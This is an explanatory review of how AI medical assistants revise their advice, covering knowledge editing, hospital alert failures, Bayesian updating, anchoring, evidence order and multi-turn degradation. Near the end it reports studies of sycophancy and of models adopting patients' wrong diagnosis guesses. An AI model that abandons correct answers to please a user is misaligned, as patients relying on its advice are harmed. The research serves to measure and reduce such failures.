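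AGM theory was designed for learning more about a world that stays the same. In *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992), Katsuno and Mendelzon call this revision and distinguish it from update, where the world has changed. They argue that the AGM postulates need drastic modification to describe updates. The encyclopedia illustrates the difference with an example in which you know that a table holds either a book or a magazine, but not both. If someone tells you that it holds a book, you can conclude that there is no magazine. You can't conclude this if they tell you that they have just put a book there, because the magazine may already have been on the table.

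In medicine, the difference matters most for past patients. Suppose an assistant has to stop recommending an antibiotic. If bacteria became resistant to it this year, last year's prescriptions may have been sound. If a new analysis shows that the drug never worked, some of last year's patients may still need treatment. "Do not recommend this drug" is the right correction in both cases, so it also needs a date and a reason to tell them apart. The WHO's change has elements of both. The WHO did recommend treatment above 20,000 until March 2024, but it may never have been true that people below 20,000 did not need treatment.

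### How clinical alerts lose track of a fact

Hospitals have long used computer programs that apply explicit rules, such as "if the patient takes this drug and has not had this test, suggest the test". People write these rules, so they should be easy to correct. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) investigated four failures at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston.

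One alert concerned amiodarone, a heart drug that can disturb the thyroid gland. The alert suggested a thyroid test for anyone who had taken the drug for at least a year and had not had the test in the past year. In November 2009 the drug's internal code in the record system changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody changed the rule, which still looked for 40. Existing patients kept the old code, so their alerts continued. New patients had the new code, but they would not have triggered an alert in their first year under either code. The number of alerts then fell gradually as new patients replaced old ones. One of the researchers found the fault by accident in February 2013, when the alert failed to appear during a demonstration.

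| Alert | Cause of the failure | Duration | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone | The drug's internal code changed | Over 3 years | 9,774 alerts missed |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Someone added two blank conditions to the rule, apparently by mistake | 850 days | 176,708 alerts missed |
| All reminders | A software upgrade changed how the reminder program handled its variables | A few days | 859,182 extra alerts |
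| Blood-thinning drugs for heart disease | An outside service stopped recognising the drugs after a restart | 19 days | 69,592 extra alerts |

These counts overstate the number of patients affected, because the same alert can appear several times for one person. The durations are more informative. Staff noticed extra alerts almost immediately, such as a mammogram reminder for a healthy two-month-old boy, but took years to notice that two other alerts were failing to appear.

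The alert failed because the rule contained its own copy of the number 40, which was not linked to the drug's entry. The medical facts about amiodarone had not changed. A truth maintenance system could have caught this, but only if someone had recorded that the rule depended on the code.

Of 29 hospital information chiefs who answered a survey by Wright and colleagues, 27 had seen at least one malfunction, and 18 attributed some malfunctions to changes in codes or data fields. The sample was small and not representative, but Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, found the same patterns across different organisations and record systems, and updates to codes were again among the causes. An advantage of written rules is that faults are easy to repair once someone finds them. The hospital fixed the amiodarone alert the day after the demonstration.

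### Editing a fact in a model's weights

A language model has no such rule to repair, so *knowledge editing* changes its weights from W to W + ΔW, choosing ΔW so that the model gives a new answer to a particular question. The simplest method is a few extra training steps on a sentence such as "Keir Starmer was elected prime minister of the UK". Other methods, such as MEMIT, calculate a change for selected layers of the model. An edit should also work when someone rephrases the question and leave unrelated facts unchanged.

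Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025), in *PropMEND*, ask for more than this. After an edit changes who the prime minister is, the model should also be able to give the prime minister's birth year, which requires combining the new fact with an old one. They tested several methods on Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from 2024, using RippleEdits (Cohen and colleagues, 2024), a set of questions about the consequences of changing single facts. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. For the last two columns, the correct answer does not appear in the new fact.

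| Method | Answer is stated in the new fact | Answer follows from the new fact | Answer should not change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 11.6 | 9.2 | 27.7 |
| Further training of all weights | 76.0 | 7.8 | 16.0 |
| MEMIT (standard version) | 17.0 | 12.7 | 24.5 |
| MEND (standard version) | 64.5 | 8.2 | 23.6 |
| PropMEND | 75.7 | 22.4 | 35.4 |
| Weights unchanged, new fact in the prompt | 36.7 | 22.4 | 28.7 |

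After further training, the model could repeat the new fact, but it was no better at drawing correct conclusions from it and became less accurate on answers that should have stayed the same. A test that only checked whether the model could repeat the new fact would have missed both problems.

Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*. Ordinary training teaches a model to predict text from a fixed collection, which does not require it to learn how to revise one fact in light of another. There is little reason to expect a few more steps of the same training to produce that skill. The weights also do not contain a list of justifications that an editing method could follow. If a model has learned from thousands of separate examples to answer "wait" for patients like the man with a reading of 3,000, it resembles Abe more than Bob, and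 changing the threshold may not change its advice.

The same team measured the failure in a more controlled experiment. They trained a model with 83 million parameters, tiny by current standards, on sentences about an invented world in which, for example, a person's education made some occupations more likely. They then used Bayes' rule to calculate what the model should answer after each edit. The edited model always reproduced the new fact, but when that fact should also have changed a related answer, such as the person's occupation, the model got the related answer right only 1 percent of the time. Its answers about other people hardly changed, as they should. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that a larger model might do better, since theirs had not learned even basic logic.

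They also list twelve conceptual problems, several of which concern what a correct edit would be. If someone tells a model that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots, it is unclear whether the model should conclude that both are American, both Canadian or both something else. Deleting "this drug is the first choice" does not establish which drug should replace it. Consequences that are only probable are even harder to settle. A trial showing that a drug fails in adults should lower one's confidence that it works in children, but experts could reasonably disagree about how much. Human advisers face these difficulties too, so the difficulties are not arguments against editing in particular.

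Other problems on the list are specific to language models. An edit is usually a sentence with no source, so the model has no basis for judging how much weight to give it. A model can express 80 percent confidence in two ways, by producing an answer with a probability of 0.8 or by writing "I am 80 percent sure", and an edit may change one without the other. If the advice is near a decision threshold, the recommendation could then be inconsistent with the stated probability. Because a model learns from many authors, it may reproduce different authors' views in different contexts, so an edit that works for one style of question may fail for another.

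Published success rates may also be too optimistic for medical use. Nearly all evaluations replace a true fact with a false one, but a hospital would need to correct a model's mistakes, which earlier work by Hase and others found is harder than inserting falsehoods.

### Progress in 2025 and 2026

In PropMEND, Liu and colleagues trained a second network on thousands of example edits with follow-up questions. This network learned to adjust each weight change so that the edited model would also answer the follow-up questions correctly. It raised accuracy on inferred answers from 9.2 to 22.4 percent. Some of the remaining errors occur because the test relies on facts the model may never have learned. For example, after an edit that makes Starmer prime minister, a model cannot name the prime minister's siblings if it never learned who Starmer's siblings are.

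Liu and colleagues therefore wrote a second test about invented people with links to well-known places and things. PropMEND answered 64.0 percent of the follow-up questions correctly when they resembled its training examples, but only 17.7 percent in the hardest case, where both the kinds of relation and the things they involved were new. It seems to have learned to apply edits to the kinds of consequence it saw in training more than to work out consequences in general. This is a serious limitation for medical advice, because the most important consequences may be ones that nobody thought to include in training.

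Other recent methods have similar trouble. *SUIT* (2025) compares three of them on 100 RippleEdits changes to facts about well-known subjects. They got 19 to 26 percent of the logical consequences right, and none of the questions that reach the new fact through a different subject. *ChainEdit* (2025) uses logical rules to carry edits to related facts, which restores some of the explicit links of truth maintenance. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) extends editing to models that fill in gaps throughout a text instead of writing from left to right. Two of these models, LLaDA and Dream, scored 33 and 50 percent on logical consequences, but on only nine and eight edits, too few to show an improvement.

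### Supplying the corrected text instead

The last row of the table above is the most useful for choosing a method today, because placing the new fact in the prompt produced as many correct inferences as PropMEND without special training or changes to the weights. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports a similar pattern in the original RippleEdits experiments, where methods that changed the weights handled fewer than half of the related facts correctly and methods that used the prompt did better. The low score for answers stated in the prompt (36.7 percent) probably reflects the model's small size, since much larger assistants nearly always accept a statement they have just been given.

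Supplied text also has practical advantages. A guideline comes with a date and a source, so the assistant can judge whether to trust it and whether it applies to past patients. Anyone can read, replace or remove it, and the same file works with newer models. On this evidence, a clinic that wants its assistant to follow a revised recommendation should supply the text rather than edit the model's weights.

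The main disadvantage is that the text has to be present whenever it is relevant. Suppose a doctor asks how often to repeat the blood test for a patient with a reading of 3,000 who is not on treatment. The question does not mention treatment thresholds, so a search might not retrieve the WHO's revision, and the assistant could give a sensible testing schedule for a patient who should now be taking medicine. The old threshold is still in the weights and can shape the answer whenever the new one is missing. Hase and colleagues consider research on editing necessary because developers need some way to control what a model has stored. Pinter and Elhadad, whose 2023 critique they discuss, prefer research on alternatives such as updating the document collections that models search.

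Neither method changes advice that an assistant has already given. The man's file will still contain the letter advising him to wait, even if the assistant would answer correctly when asked again. To find such letters, a clinic would have to store each recommendation with the guideline version and test results it was based on, much as Doyle's systems did. When the WHO publishes a revision, staff could then search for every recommendation that used the old version and ask the assistant to reconsider it. They would need to test that search regularly, because a broken link would fail silently, as the amiodarone alert did.

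## Does an assistant revise its judgement correctly as evidence about a case arrives?

A patient's test results can change within hours, while guidelines change every few years, so an assistant that follows a patient will have to revise its judgement much more often for new results than for new guidelines. Under Bayes' rule, each revision should move the probability in the right direction and by the right amount, and the final probability should be the same whatever order the evidence came in.

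The requirements are easiest to see on a logarithmic scale, where multiplying odds by a likelihood ratio becomes addition. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) uses decibans, which are ten times the base-10 logarithm of the odds or of the likelihood ratio. The patient with a 0.30 probability of disease starts at −3.7 decibans, and her treatment threshold of 0.20 is at −6.0. A result with a likelihood ratio of 0.7 subtracts 1.5 decibans, and one with a ratio of 0.4 subtracts 4.0. Together they bring her to −9.2, a probability of about 0.11, whichever comes first.

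The third requirement applies only when the evidence concerns something that stays fixed. If a patient's oxygen level rises from 88 percent in the morning to 95 percent in the evening, she is recovering, but the same readings in reverse order mean that she is getting worse.

### Direction and size

Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, tested models on the records of 2,000 intensive-care patients from MIMIC-IV, a public database of anonymised hospital records. Half went onto a ventilator between 12 and 72 hours after admission, and the other half, matched for sex, age and type of unit, did not. At 6, 12, 18 and 24 hours, a model received a summary of the patient's measurements and estimated the probability that the patient would need invasive ventilation in the next 24 hours. This produced 6,580 snapshots, all from before any ventilation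 began. Most of the results are for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with its visible reasoning switched off.

In one experiment, Zeng and Zhang kept the patient's previous measurements and the model's previous estimate fixed and invented the next set of measurements. The table shows how many percentage points the estimated risk moved on average.

| Change in breaths per minute, oxygen saturation and oxygen supply | When the patient got worse | When the patient improved |
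|---|---|---|
| 4 breaths, 2 points, 1 litre per minute | +16.4 | −11.7 |
| 8 breaths, 4 points, 2 litres per minute | +30.9 | −18.7 |
| 14 breaths, 7 points, 4 litres per minute | +45.2 | −25.6 |

Qwen3-8B revised its judgement in the right direction at least 97 percent of the time when the patient got worse and at least 87 percent of the time when she improved. Stronger evidence nearly always changed its judgement more, and repeating the old measurements hardly changed it. Even a small model therefore met the first requirement fairly well.

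The gap between the two columns is harder to interpret. Zeng and Zhang worry that a model responding more to bad news than good will be slow to lower a high estimate as a patient recovers. Some of the gap could arise because a low estimate has more room to rise than to fall, so they divided each change by the room available. After this adjustment, the weakest evidence had slightly more effect when it was good news, but moderate and strong evidence still had more effect when it was bad news.

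However, equal changes in a measurement are not equal evidence. A patient with an oxygen saturation of 96 percent is in trouble if she loses 7 points, but she can gain at most 4, and a doctor would learn little from that gain. A breathing rate of 20 can't fall by 14 and still be healthy. The experiment capped the changes at physiological limits, which makes the "matched" improvements smaller for patients who were already close to normal. To show that the asymmetry is an error, we would need to know how often patients with each pattern went on to need a ventilator, but the experiment has no such outcomes because its measurements were made up.

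Igoe and colleagues' benchmark, EDB-Bio, makes it possible to compare the size of each revision with real outcomes. It contains 96,000 hypotheses from three areas of biology, such as that a certain drug lowers the activity of a particular gene in one line of cancer cells. A model states the probability that a hypothesis is true, then revises it as up to 16 results from related experiments arrive one at a time. The model is not shown the result of the experiment that tests the hypothesis directly, which serves as the correct answer. On average, all three models tested (Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen3-30B-A3B) raised their probabilities after supporting results, lowered them after refuting ones, and changed them little after inconclusive ones.

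The models did much worse on the size of their revisions. A revision of +10 decibans multiplies a hypothesis's odds by ten. If revisions of this size are correct, hypotheses revised by this much should have ten times the odds of being true as hypotheses that started at the same probability and were barely revised. Igoe and colleagues summarise this relationship as a slope, which is 1 when revisions are the right size and below 1 when they are too large. Qwen3 without reasoning had a slope of 0.13, so its revisions were about eight times as large as the outcomes justified. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had higher slopes, but theirs were also below 1.

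Some of this apparent overreaction may be noise. If a model's stated probability varies randomly between replies, the variation counts as revision but is unrelated to the outcome, which lowers the slope. The practical effect is similar either way, since a single result will move the advice across a threshold more often than it should.

Both frontier models could still tell better hypotheses from worse ones. Claude Opus 5 had an AUROC of 0.75 and GPT-5.6 Sol had 0.74. AUROC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen true hypothesis a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing scores 0.5. But the models' stated probabilities were so poorly calibrated, usually too low, that they were no more accurate overall than saying 50 percent every time. An assistant like this could rank patients by risk reasonably well and still put many of them on the wrong side of a treatment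 threshold.

### Comparing revisions with those of clinicians

Medical educators test the same skill in people with script concordance tests. *Script Concordance Tests* (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008) describes them as a way to assess reasoning in ambiguous situations. Each question gives a short case, a possible diagnosis or treatment, and a new piece of information. The candidate rates on a five-point scale whether the new information makes the diagnosis or treatment more or less appropriate. A panel of experienced clinicians answers the same questions, and the candidate's score depends on how closely their answers match the panel's, with partial credit for reasonable differences.

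McCoy and colleagues tested language models on 750 of these questions, collected from ten international datasets. They released the work as a preprint, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, and published it in NEJM AI in 2025. The models did better than medical students but worse than residents and senior doctors, according to Pittman's summary in *Teaching AI to Think Like a Clinician*. AusDoc's *AI can’t beat doctors at this clinical reasoning test* names ChatGPT, Google Gemini and DeepSeek among the systems tested and attributes the shortfall to overconfidence. That explanation fits the oversized revisions in EDB-Bio, although those models are newer.

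The comparison is limited because it uses the panel's opinion as the correct answer. If experienced clinicians overreact to a certain kind of result, a model that responds correctly will lose marks.

Studies of diagnostic accuracy have more mixed results. Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* describes a study of 21 models that diagnosed increasingly well from complete information but struggled to list the possible diagnoses when information was missing. The medical reference service epocrates reports on a 2026 study in *Science* of 76 emergency cases, in which a model from OpenAI's o1 series had its largest advantage over physicians when the least information was available. At triage, it named the right or nearly right diagnosis in 67 percent of cases, compared with 50 to 55 percent for the physicians. Both studies scored the diagnoses rather than how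 the models revised them, so a model could do well on average at every stage and still give too much weight to a particular test result.

### Anchoring on an earlier estimate

In ordinary use, an assistant receives its previous estimate along with the new evidence. *Anchoring* means giving an earlier estimate more weight than the evidence behind it justifies. To measure the effect of anchoring, Zeng and Zhang had the model make two assessments of each snapshot after a patient's first, one from the current data alone and one with its previous assessment added.

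Adding the previous assessment made the estimate less accurate in 46 percent of the 4,580 snapshots and more accurate in 30 percent. The average error rose by 3.6 percentage points. The team repeated the comparison with seven other open models (Qwen3-32B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B, two Mistral models and two MedGemma models), all with between 4 and 32 billion parameters. The average error rose for all seven, by at least 0.4 points, and larger models were not consistently better. In a second set of 2,000 patients, Qwen3-8B had to predict the need for drugs that raise blood pressure. The result was nearly the same, with 47 percent of the estimates less accurate and 29 percent more accurate.

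These comparisons can't isolate the influence of the earlier estimate, because patients' conditions were changing too. Zeng and Zhang therefore kept the current evidence fixed and replaced the previous risk estimate with a number they chose. Raising that number from 10 to 90 percent increased the new estimate by 26 points on average, and by 24 points in the blood pressure group.

The 26-point shift doesn't by itself prove an error, because a previous estimate deserves some weight if it draws on information missing from the current data. Someone who took the supplied number as a summary of separate evidence, and found the current snapshot uninformative, should move by the full 80 points. The prompt also invited some reliance on the previous assessment by telling the model to keep or revise it.

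In this experiment, however, the model's real earlier estimates contained little extra information. Each snapshot summarised the previous 24 hours, including the highest and lowest values, and no snapshot came later than 24 hours after admission. The current data therefore covered nearly everything the earlier estimate was based on, except the order of events. Giving that estimate extra weight counts the same measurements twice. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) discusses this problem, which engineers call data incest and which can also arise when several AI systems pass reports to one another.

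The evidence that anchoring occurred is stronger than the evidence that it made the estimates worse. Qwen3-8B was barely better than guessing at which patients would need a ventilator, with an AUROC of 0.545 without the earlier assessment and 0.541 with it. Its mean squared error of 0.281 was worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always predicting 50 percent. An earlier estimate from such a model is mostly noise, so relying on it is unlikely to help. Anchoring might do less harm, or none, to a model that predicted well. Zeng and Zhang acknowledge that their models' predictions were weak and that the results may not apply to models built for the task.

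Adding the earlier assessment also raised the estimated risk by 9.5 points on average. A general rise makes the estimate worse for every patient who does not need a ventilator in the next 24 hours, which was the case in at least half of the snapshots. Part of the difference between 46 and 30 percent could therefore come from a general tendency to estimate higher risk when a history is present, rather than a tendency to stay close to a particular number. The experiment with supplied numbers avoids this problem. Zeng and Zhang report that misleading numbers in that experiment raised the average error by 0.262 compared with helpful ones, but this is the same 26-point shift expressed as an error.

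### Reducing the influence of the earlier estimate

Zeng and Zhang tried two instructions. One told Qwen3-8B to assess the current evidence before looking at its previous assessment, and the other warned it that the previous assessment could be wrong or out of date. Each reduced the pull towards the earlier estimate by only about 1.4 points. The first had no measurable effect on accuracy, and the second slightly reduced it.

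They also tested a rule called Evidence-Validated Longitudinal Update (EVLU), which works outside the model:

1. Obtain one estimate from the current data alone and another that also uses the previous assessment.
2. Compare seven respiratory measurements with their values in the last snapshot. Each counts as +1 if it has clearly worsened, −1 if it has clearly improved, and 0 otherwise.
3. Keep the estimate that uses the previous assessment only if the total is large enough and points in the same direction as the difference between the two estimates. Otherwise, use the estimate from the current data alone.

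Without the rule, when using the previous assessment changed accuracy, it made it worse 60 percent of the time. When the rule required a total of at least 2 in either direction, this figure fell to 47 percent. Keeping the same number of revisions at random left it at 60 percent, so the revisions kept by the rule were better than a random selection. But the rule kept the previous assessment's influence in only 5.6 percent of snapshots, and the average error was no lower than when the model never saw its previous assessment. On these data, a hospital would do just as well asking the question afresh each time, which is simpler.

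### The order of the evidence

Current models give different answers when the same evidence arrives in a different order. *Elicitation Matters* (2026) compares a language model with a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method for estimating an unknown function from a few observations. The Gaussian process reached the same final state whatever order the observations arrived in, but the language model did not.

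Studies differ on whether models give more weight to earlier or later evidence. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026), models were more likely to keep their prior belief when supporting documents came before opposing ones. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) also reports that Gemma 4, an open model from Google, favoured earlier items, but the size of the effect varied about fivefold with how the prompt presented them. In an arithmetic test in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), however, every model gave more weight to later messages.

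That paper describes both patterns with a single parameter. When it is zero, evidence adds up as Bayes' rule requires. When it is positive, early evidence counts for more and the total effect of later evidence has a ceiling, so a strong enough initial belief can survive any amount of contrary evidence. An assistant like this would tend to revise too little. When the parameter is negative, the initial belief fades and the latest messages dominate, so the assistant would tend to change its judgement without good reason. The sign seems to depend on the task as well as the model, so developers probably can't fix the problem with one standard correction.

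Order may matter less than how models combine evidence. Igoe and colleagues found that earlier results had an advantage of at most about 1 deciban in the models they trained, enough to move a probability from 0.20 to about 0.24. They also found that, in Qwen3 without reasoning, the combined effect of a supporting result and a matching refuting result differed from the sum of their separate effects by 7.5 decibans, a more than fivefold difference in the odds. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* found that paraphrases of one document were often almost as persuasive as the same number of independent documents, so a blood result that appears in a laboratory report, a referral letter and a discharge summary could count nearly three times.

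*Bias by Necessity* (2026) claims to prove mathematically that models that process text from left to right must depend to some extent on the order of the evidence. According to the paper, removing this effect completely would take a number of calculations that grows like the number of possible orders, and ten pieces of evidence can be ordered in 3.6 million ways. Even if the proof is right, it does not show that the effect must be large, and a developer could reduce the effect by averaging the answers from a few random orders.

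### Recognising contrary evidence without acting on it

A model can also recognise that new evidence counts against its conclusion and still keep the conclusion. Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) tested this in *DERELAB* with logic puzzles about made-up things, so that models couldn't rely on facts from their training. For example, blickets are normally green and Dax is a blicket, so the model should conclude that Dax is green. It then learns that Dax is an exception. After each new fact, the model says whether the conclusion holds ("yes", "no" or "unknown"). In the puzzles about rules with exceptions, it also says whether the fact strengthened the conclusion, weakened it or had no effect.

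The team ran 900 conversations with each of nine models. For cases where a model had just answered "yes", they compared its accuracy after a supporting fact with its accuracy after a fact that defeated the conclusion. The table shows the difference in percentage points for some of the models. The second kind of puzzle concerned properties that members inherit from their categories.

| Model | Rules with exceptions | Inherited properties |
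|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 94 | 25 |
| GPT-5 mini | 67 | 0 |
| Qwen3 32B, reasoning off | 67 | 30 |
| Qwen3 32B, reasoning on | 1 | 7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 55 | 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 9 | 25 |

In the puzzles about exceptions, GPT-5.1 gave the right answer only 3.5 percent of the time after seeing a defeating fact. GPT-5 mini correctly said that the fact weakened the conclusion 95 percent of the time, but corrected the conclusion only 20 percent of the time. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 85 and 15 percent.

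In these puzzles, the new fact logically defeats the conclusion, so the models that kept it were wrong. In other cases, it isn't always a mistake to keep a conclusion after new evidence weakens it.

Sadhu and colleagues call the pattern confirmation bias, but simpler tendencies would also produce it. A model that always repeated its last answer would be correct after every supporting fact and wrong after every defeating one. A model that tended to say "yes" would show the same pattern. Cases where the model had said "no" and a new fact made "yes" correct would help rule out a tendency to say "yes", but the comparison doesn't include them. "Inertia" is a safer description because it doesn't assume a cause.

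Reasoning before answering nearly removed the gap for Qwen3 32B, but GPT-5 mini also reasons and still had a large gap. When Sadhu and colleagues asked models to classify the evidence before asking about the conclusion, Gemma 4 31B's accuracy at recognising weakening facts fell from 97 to 26 percent, and most of the models tested this way also became worse at correcting the conclusion. A developer who wants an assistant to judge each new result before revising its advice should therefore check that this step improves the advice.

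### Cases that arrive in pieces

People seldom give an assistant all the relevant facts at once. A patient may ask about a cough, then mention that she smokes, and later add that she has lost weight. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) measured how this affects the performance of 15 models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3. It split 600 tasks, such as writing code or solving arithmetic problems, into short pieces that a simulated user revealed one message at a time.

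Every model did worse on every task when the task was split across messages than when it received the full task at the start, with an average drop of 39 percent. Splitting the tasks lost little information, since the models scored about 95 percent as well as on the originals when they received all the pieces in one message. Most of the decline was in reliability. Across ten attempts at the same task, the gap between a model's good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100. Splitting a task across two messages was enough to cause the problem in GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the two models the team tested for this.

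Laban and Hayashi found that the models often attempted a full answer before they had the facts, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then relied on that answer when the facts arrived. The models also gave too much weight to the first and last messages and too little to those in the middle. This resembles the anchoring in the intensive-care study, except that here the early answer was based on guesses about facts the user had not yet supplied. An assistant that asked about smoking before suggesting a cause for the cough would have fewer assumptions to correct later.

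The same experiments suggest that part of the loss comes from the old conversation itself. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 59 when the facts arrived one by one. Repeating all the facts in a final message raised its score to 77, but putting them in a single message in a new conversation raised it to 91. Much of the remaining 14-point gap is probably due to the earlier exchange still being in view. A user whose case has come out gradually would therefore do best to summarize the facts and paste the summary into a new conversation.

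Newer experiments still find a loss. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) reports gaps of 14 to 22 points for Luna, Grok, GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Qwen, and *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) finds that letting the model search for documents does not remove the loss. Splitting up a question can add another problem by changing which documents the search finds.

*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) uses patients' real questions and follow-ups. GPT-5's answers scored 75 out of 100 on the first question but 59 later in the conversation, and Claude Haiku's fell from 72 to 47 by the third question. These declines are weaker evidence about how well assistants revise their judgement, because the follow-ups were different questions and may have been harder.

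### Training models to revise their estimates

Developers can train models directly for this skill. Igoe and colleagues had Qwen3-30B-A3B state a probability p for each of their biological hypotheses and rewarded it with 1 − (p − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the hypothesis was true and 0 if it was false. Under this strictly proper scoring rule, a model gets the highest expected reward only by stating the probability it actually assigns. The training raised the slope from 0.13 to 0.89, close to the ideal of 1, and reduced the error in combining results from 7.5 decibans to less than 1 deciban. The trained models' probabilities were also more accurate than always answering 50 percent in all three areas of biology, which neither frontier model had achieved overall.

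Accurate final estimates did not guarantee revisions of the right size. Another version of the model, which produced a number directly instead of writing it as text, had the most accurate estimates, but its slope was only 0.41. A developer who tests only the final probability could therefore choose a model that overreacts at every step.

Better probabilities also helped in deciding what to find out next, the option that Pauker and Kassirer added to the threshold model. A separate program used the trained models to calculate which experiment should reduce the uncertainty most, and its first choice yielded about 2.5 times as much information as the best choice by a frontier model. But when the team asked the trained model directly to pick an experiment, it did no better than the other models.

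It is unclear how far these gains would extend to patients. When Igoe and colleagues trained the direct-output version on two areas of biology and tested it on the third, it kept between 26 and 70 percent of its performance. Its probabilities were still on roughly the right scale, but it had lost much of its ability to distinguish true hypotheses from false ones. The scale may have carried over only because half the hypotheses in every area were true. Diseases vary much more in how common they are, so a medical version would need training cases in which diseases appear at realistic rates.

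*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (2026) uses a task in which a model recommends flights after seeing a few clues about what a traveller wants. Training on the outputs of a program that applies Bayes' rule made the model's recommendations nearly Bayesian, but training on the correct answers did not. This is probably because the program's outputs indicate how uncertain the model should be after only two or three clues, while the correct answers don't. The trained model also represented quantities from Bayes' rule in its middle layers and used them, to some extent, in its recommendations.

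*Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* adds a training term that penalises a model for reaching different judgements when the same evidence arrives in a different order. This mainly made judgements more consistent across orders. The method also aims to prevent double counting, but it requires information about which reports derive from which others. A hospital would have to record, for example, that the referral letter repeats the laboratory's result.

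## Does an assistant change its advice when nothing relevant has changed?

An assistant's advice should stay the same until new evidence arrives. It can still change for three reasons unrelated to the patient. The model's output may vary from run to run, the user may reword the question or add an irrelevant detail, or the user may object without giving a reason. Researchers have to test for these separately because a model can be insensitive to one and very sensitive to another.

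### Repeated runs

The simplest test is to ask the same question several times. In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) ran each prompt ten times with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models received a table from DESeq2, a standard statistical program that estimates which genes are more active in one experimental condition than in another. They had to select genes by stated rules, such as a limit on the false discovery rate (the expected share of false positives among the selected genes). The correct list is determined by DESeq2's figures.

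The score is the number of genes that appear in both lists divided by the number that appear in either, so 1 means identical lists and 0 means no gene in common.

| Comparison | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the correct list, false discovery rate up to 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| With the correct list, rate between 0.05 and 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| With the correct list, top 20 borderline genes | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
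| Between repeated runs, top 20 borderline genes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On the borderline task, GPT-5.2 was consistent but mostly wrong. It gave the same list of 20 genes all ten times, and its score of 0.14 means that only about 5 of them belonged there.

Claude's zeros are harder to interpret because they may not reflect its statistical reasoning. In a separate ranking task, it listed 20 gene names per run that did not appear in the table, and a fault in how the table reached the model could produce the same pattern. The study also used only one dataset.

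Short, rule-based answers are probably the easiest to repeat. Laban and Hayashi found much larger differences between runs when users revealed longer tasks piece by piece.

### Rewording and irrelevant detail

Riasat also asked each model for the top 20 borderline genes, using two wordings of the request. GPT-5.2's two lists shared about 17 genes, Gemini 3's shared about 3, and Claude's were identical. Gemini had matched the correct list perfectly on the earlier borderline task, so a model can give correct, repeatable answers to one prompt and still answer a similar prompt very differently.

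However, the two wordings differed slightly in meaning. One emphasised statistical significance and the other the size of the effect, and Riasat acknowledges that this may have changed the criteria. A gene can show a small difference that is almost certainly real or a large one that could be chance, so asking for the largest effects should produce a different list from asking for the most certain ones. Some of Gemini's change may therefore have been warranted. A cleaner test would use two prompts that any statistician would read as the same instruction.

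Panda, Bose and Joshi (2026), in *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry*, asked four models to score the risk that a patient would need psychiatric hospitalisation. They invented 50 patients with 15 relevant characteristics each, then added up to 50 details that should matter little or not at all, such as eye colour, pet preference and whether the patient likes chocolate. Each model scored every version five times under each of four prompt styles: one that was neutral, one that asked for formal causal logic, one that stressed the human consequences, and one that told the model to act as a clinical expert.

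The study measured instability as how far a patient's average score moved from the score without the extra details. As details accumulated, instability grew under all four styles for GPT-4o mini, under every style except the one about human consequences for Llama 3.3 70B, and only under the neutral and expert styles for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no reliable growth under most styles, but the logical style shifted its scores substantially. Some of these results are fragile. For example, the result for Claude under the expert style (p = 0.012) does not meet the significance threshold of about 0.004 that the team set to allow for its many tests.

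The prompt styles also changed more than the tone. The prompt about human consequences included an instruction to emphasise vulnerability, which is close to an instruction to weigh missed cases more heavily. The logical and expert prompts required the contributions of the individual characteristics to add up exactly, so a model that gives each of 50 trivial details a small contribution will reach a different total. The irrelevant details are therefore better evidence of unwarranted change than the styles are. Even for those details, the tests show that the scores changed, but not that they changed enough to alter who should go to hospital.

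A patient's guess about the diagnosis is a more common kind of extra detail. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* compared ordinary simulated consultations with ones in which the patient favoured a wrong diagnosis. Accuracy fell by 7 to 9 percentage points for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from 2024, and by 39 points for the older ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo. About a third of the errors would have matched the patient's guess by chance, but the actual share was 47 percent for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 81 percent for ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo, so the guess made these models more likely to give that particular wrong diagnosis.

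### Pressure without evidence

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to move towards a user's stated view at the expense of accuracy. Researchers usually measure it by challenging a model's correct answers and counting how many it abandons. *Wavering Oracles* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) also measures how models respond when the user is right.

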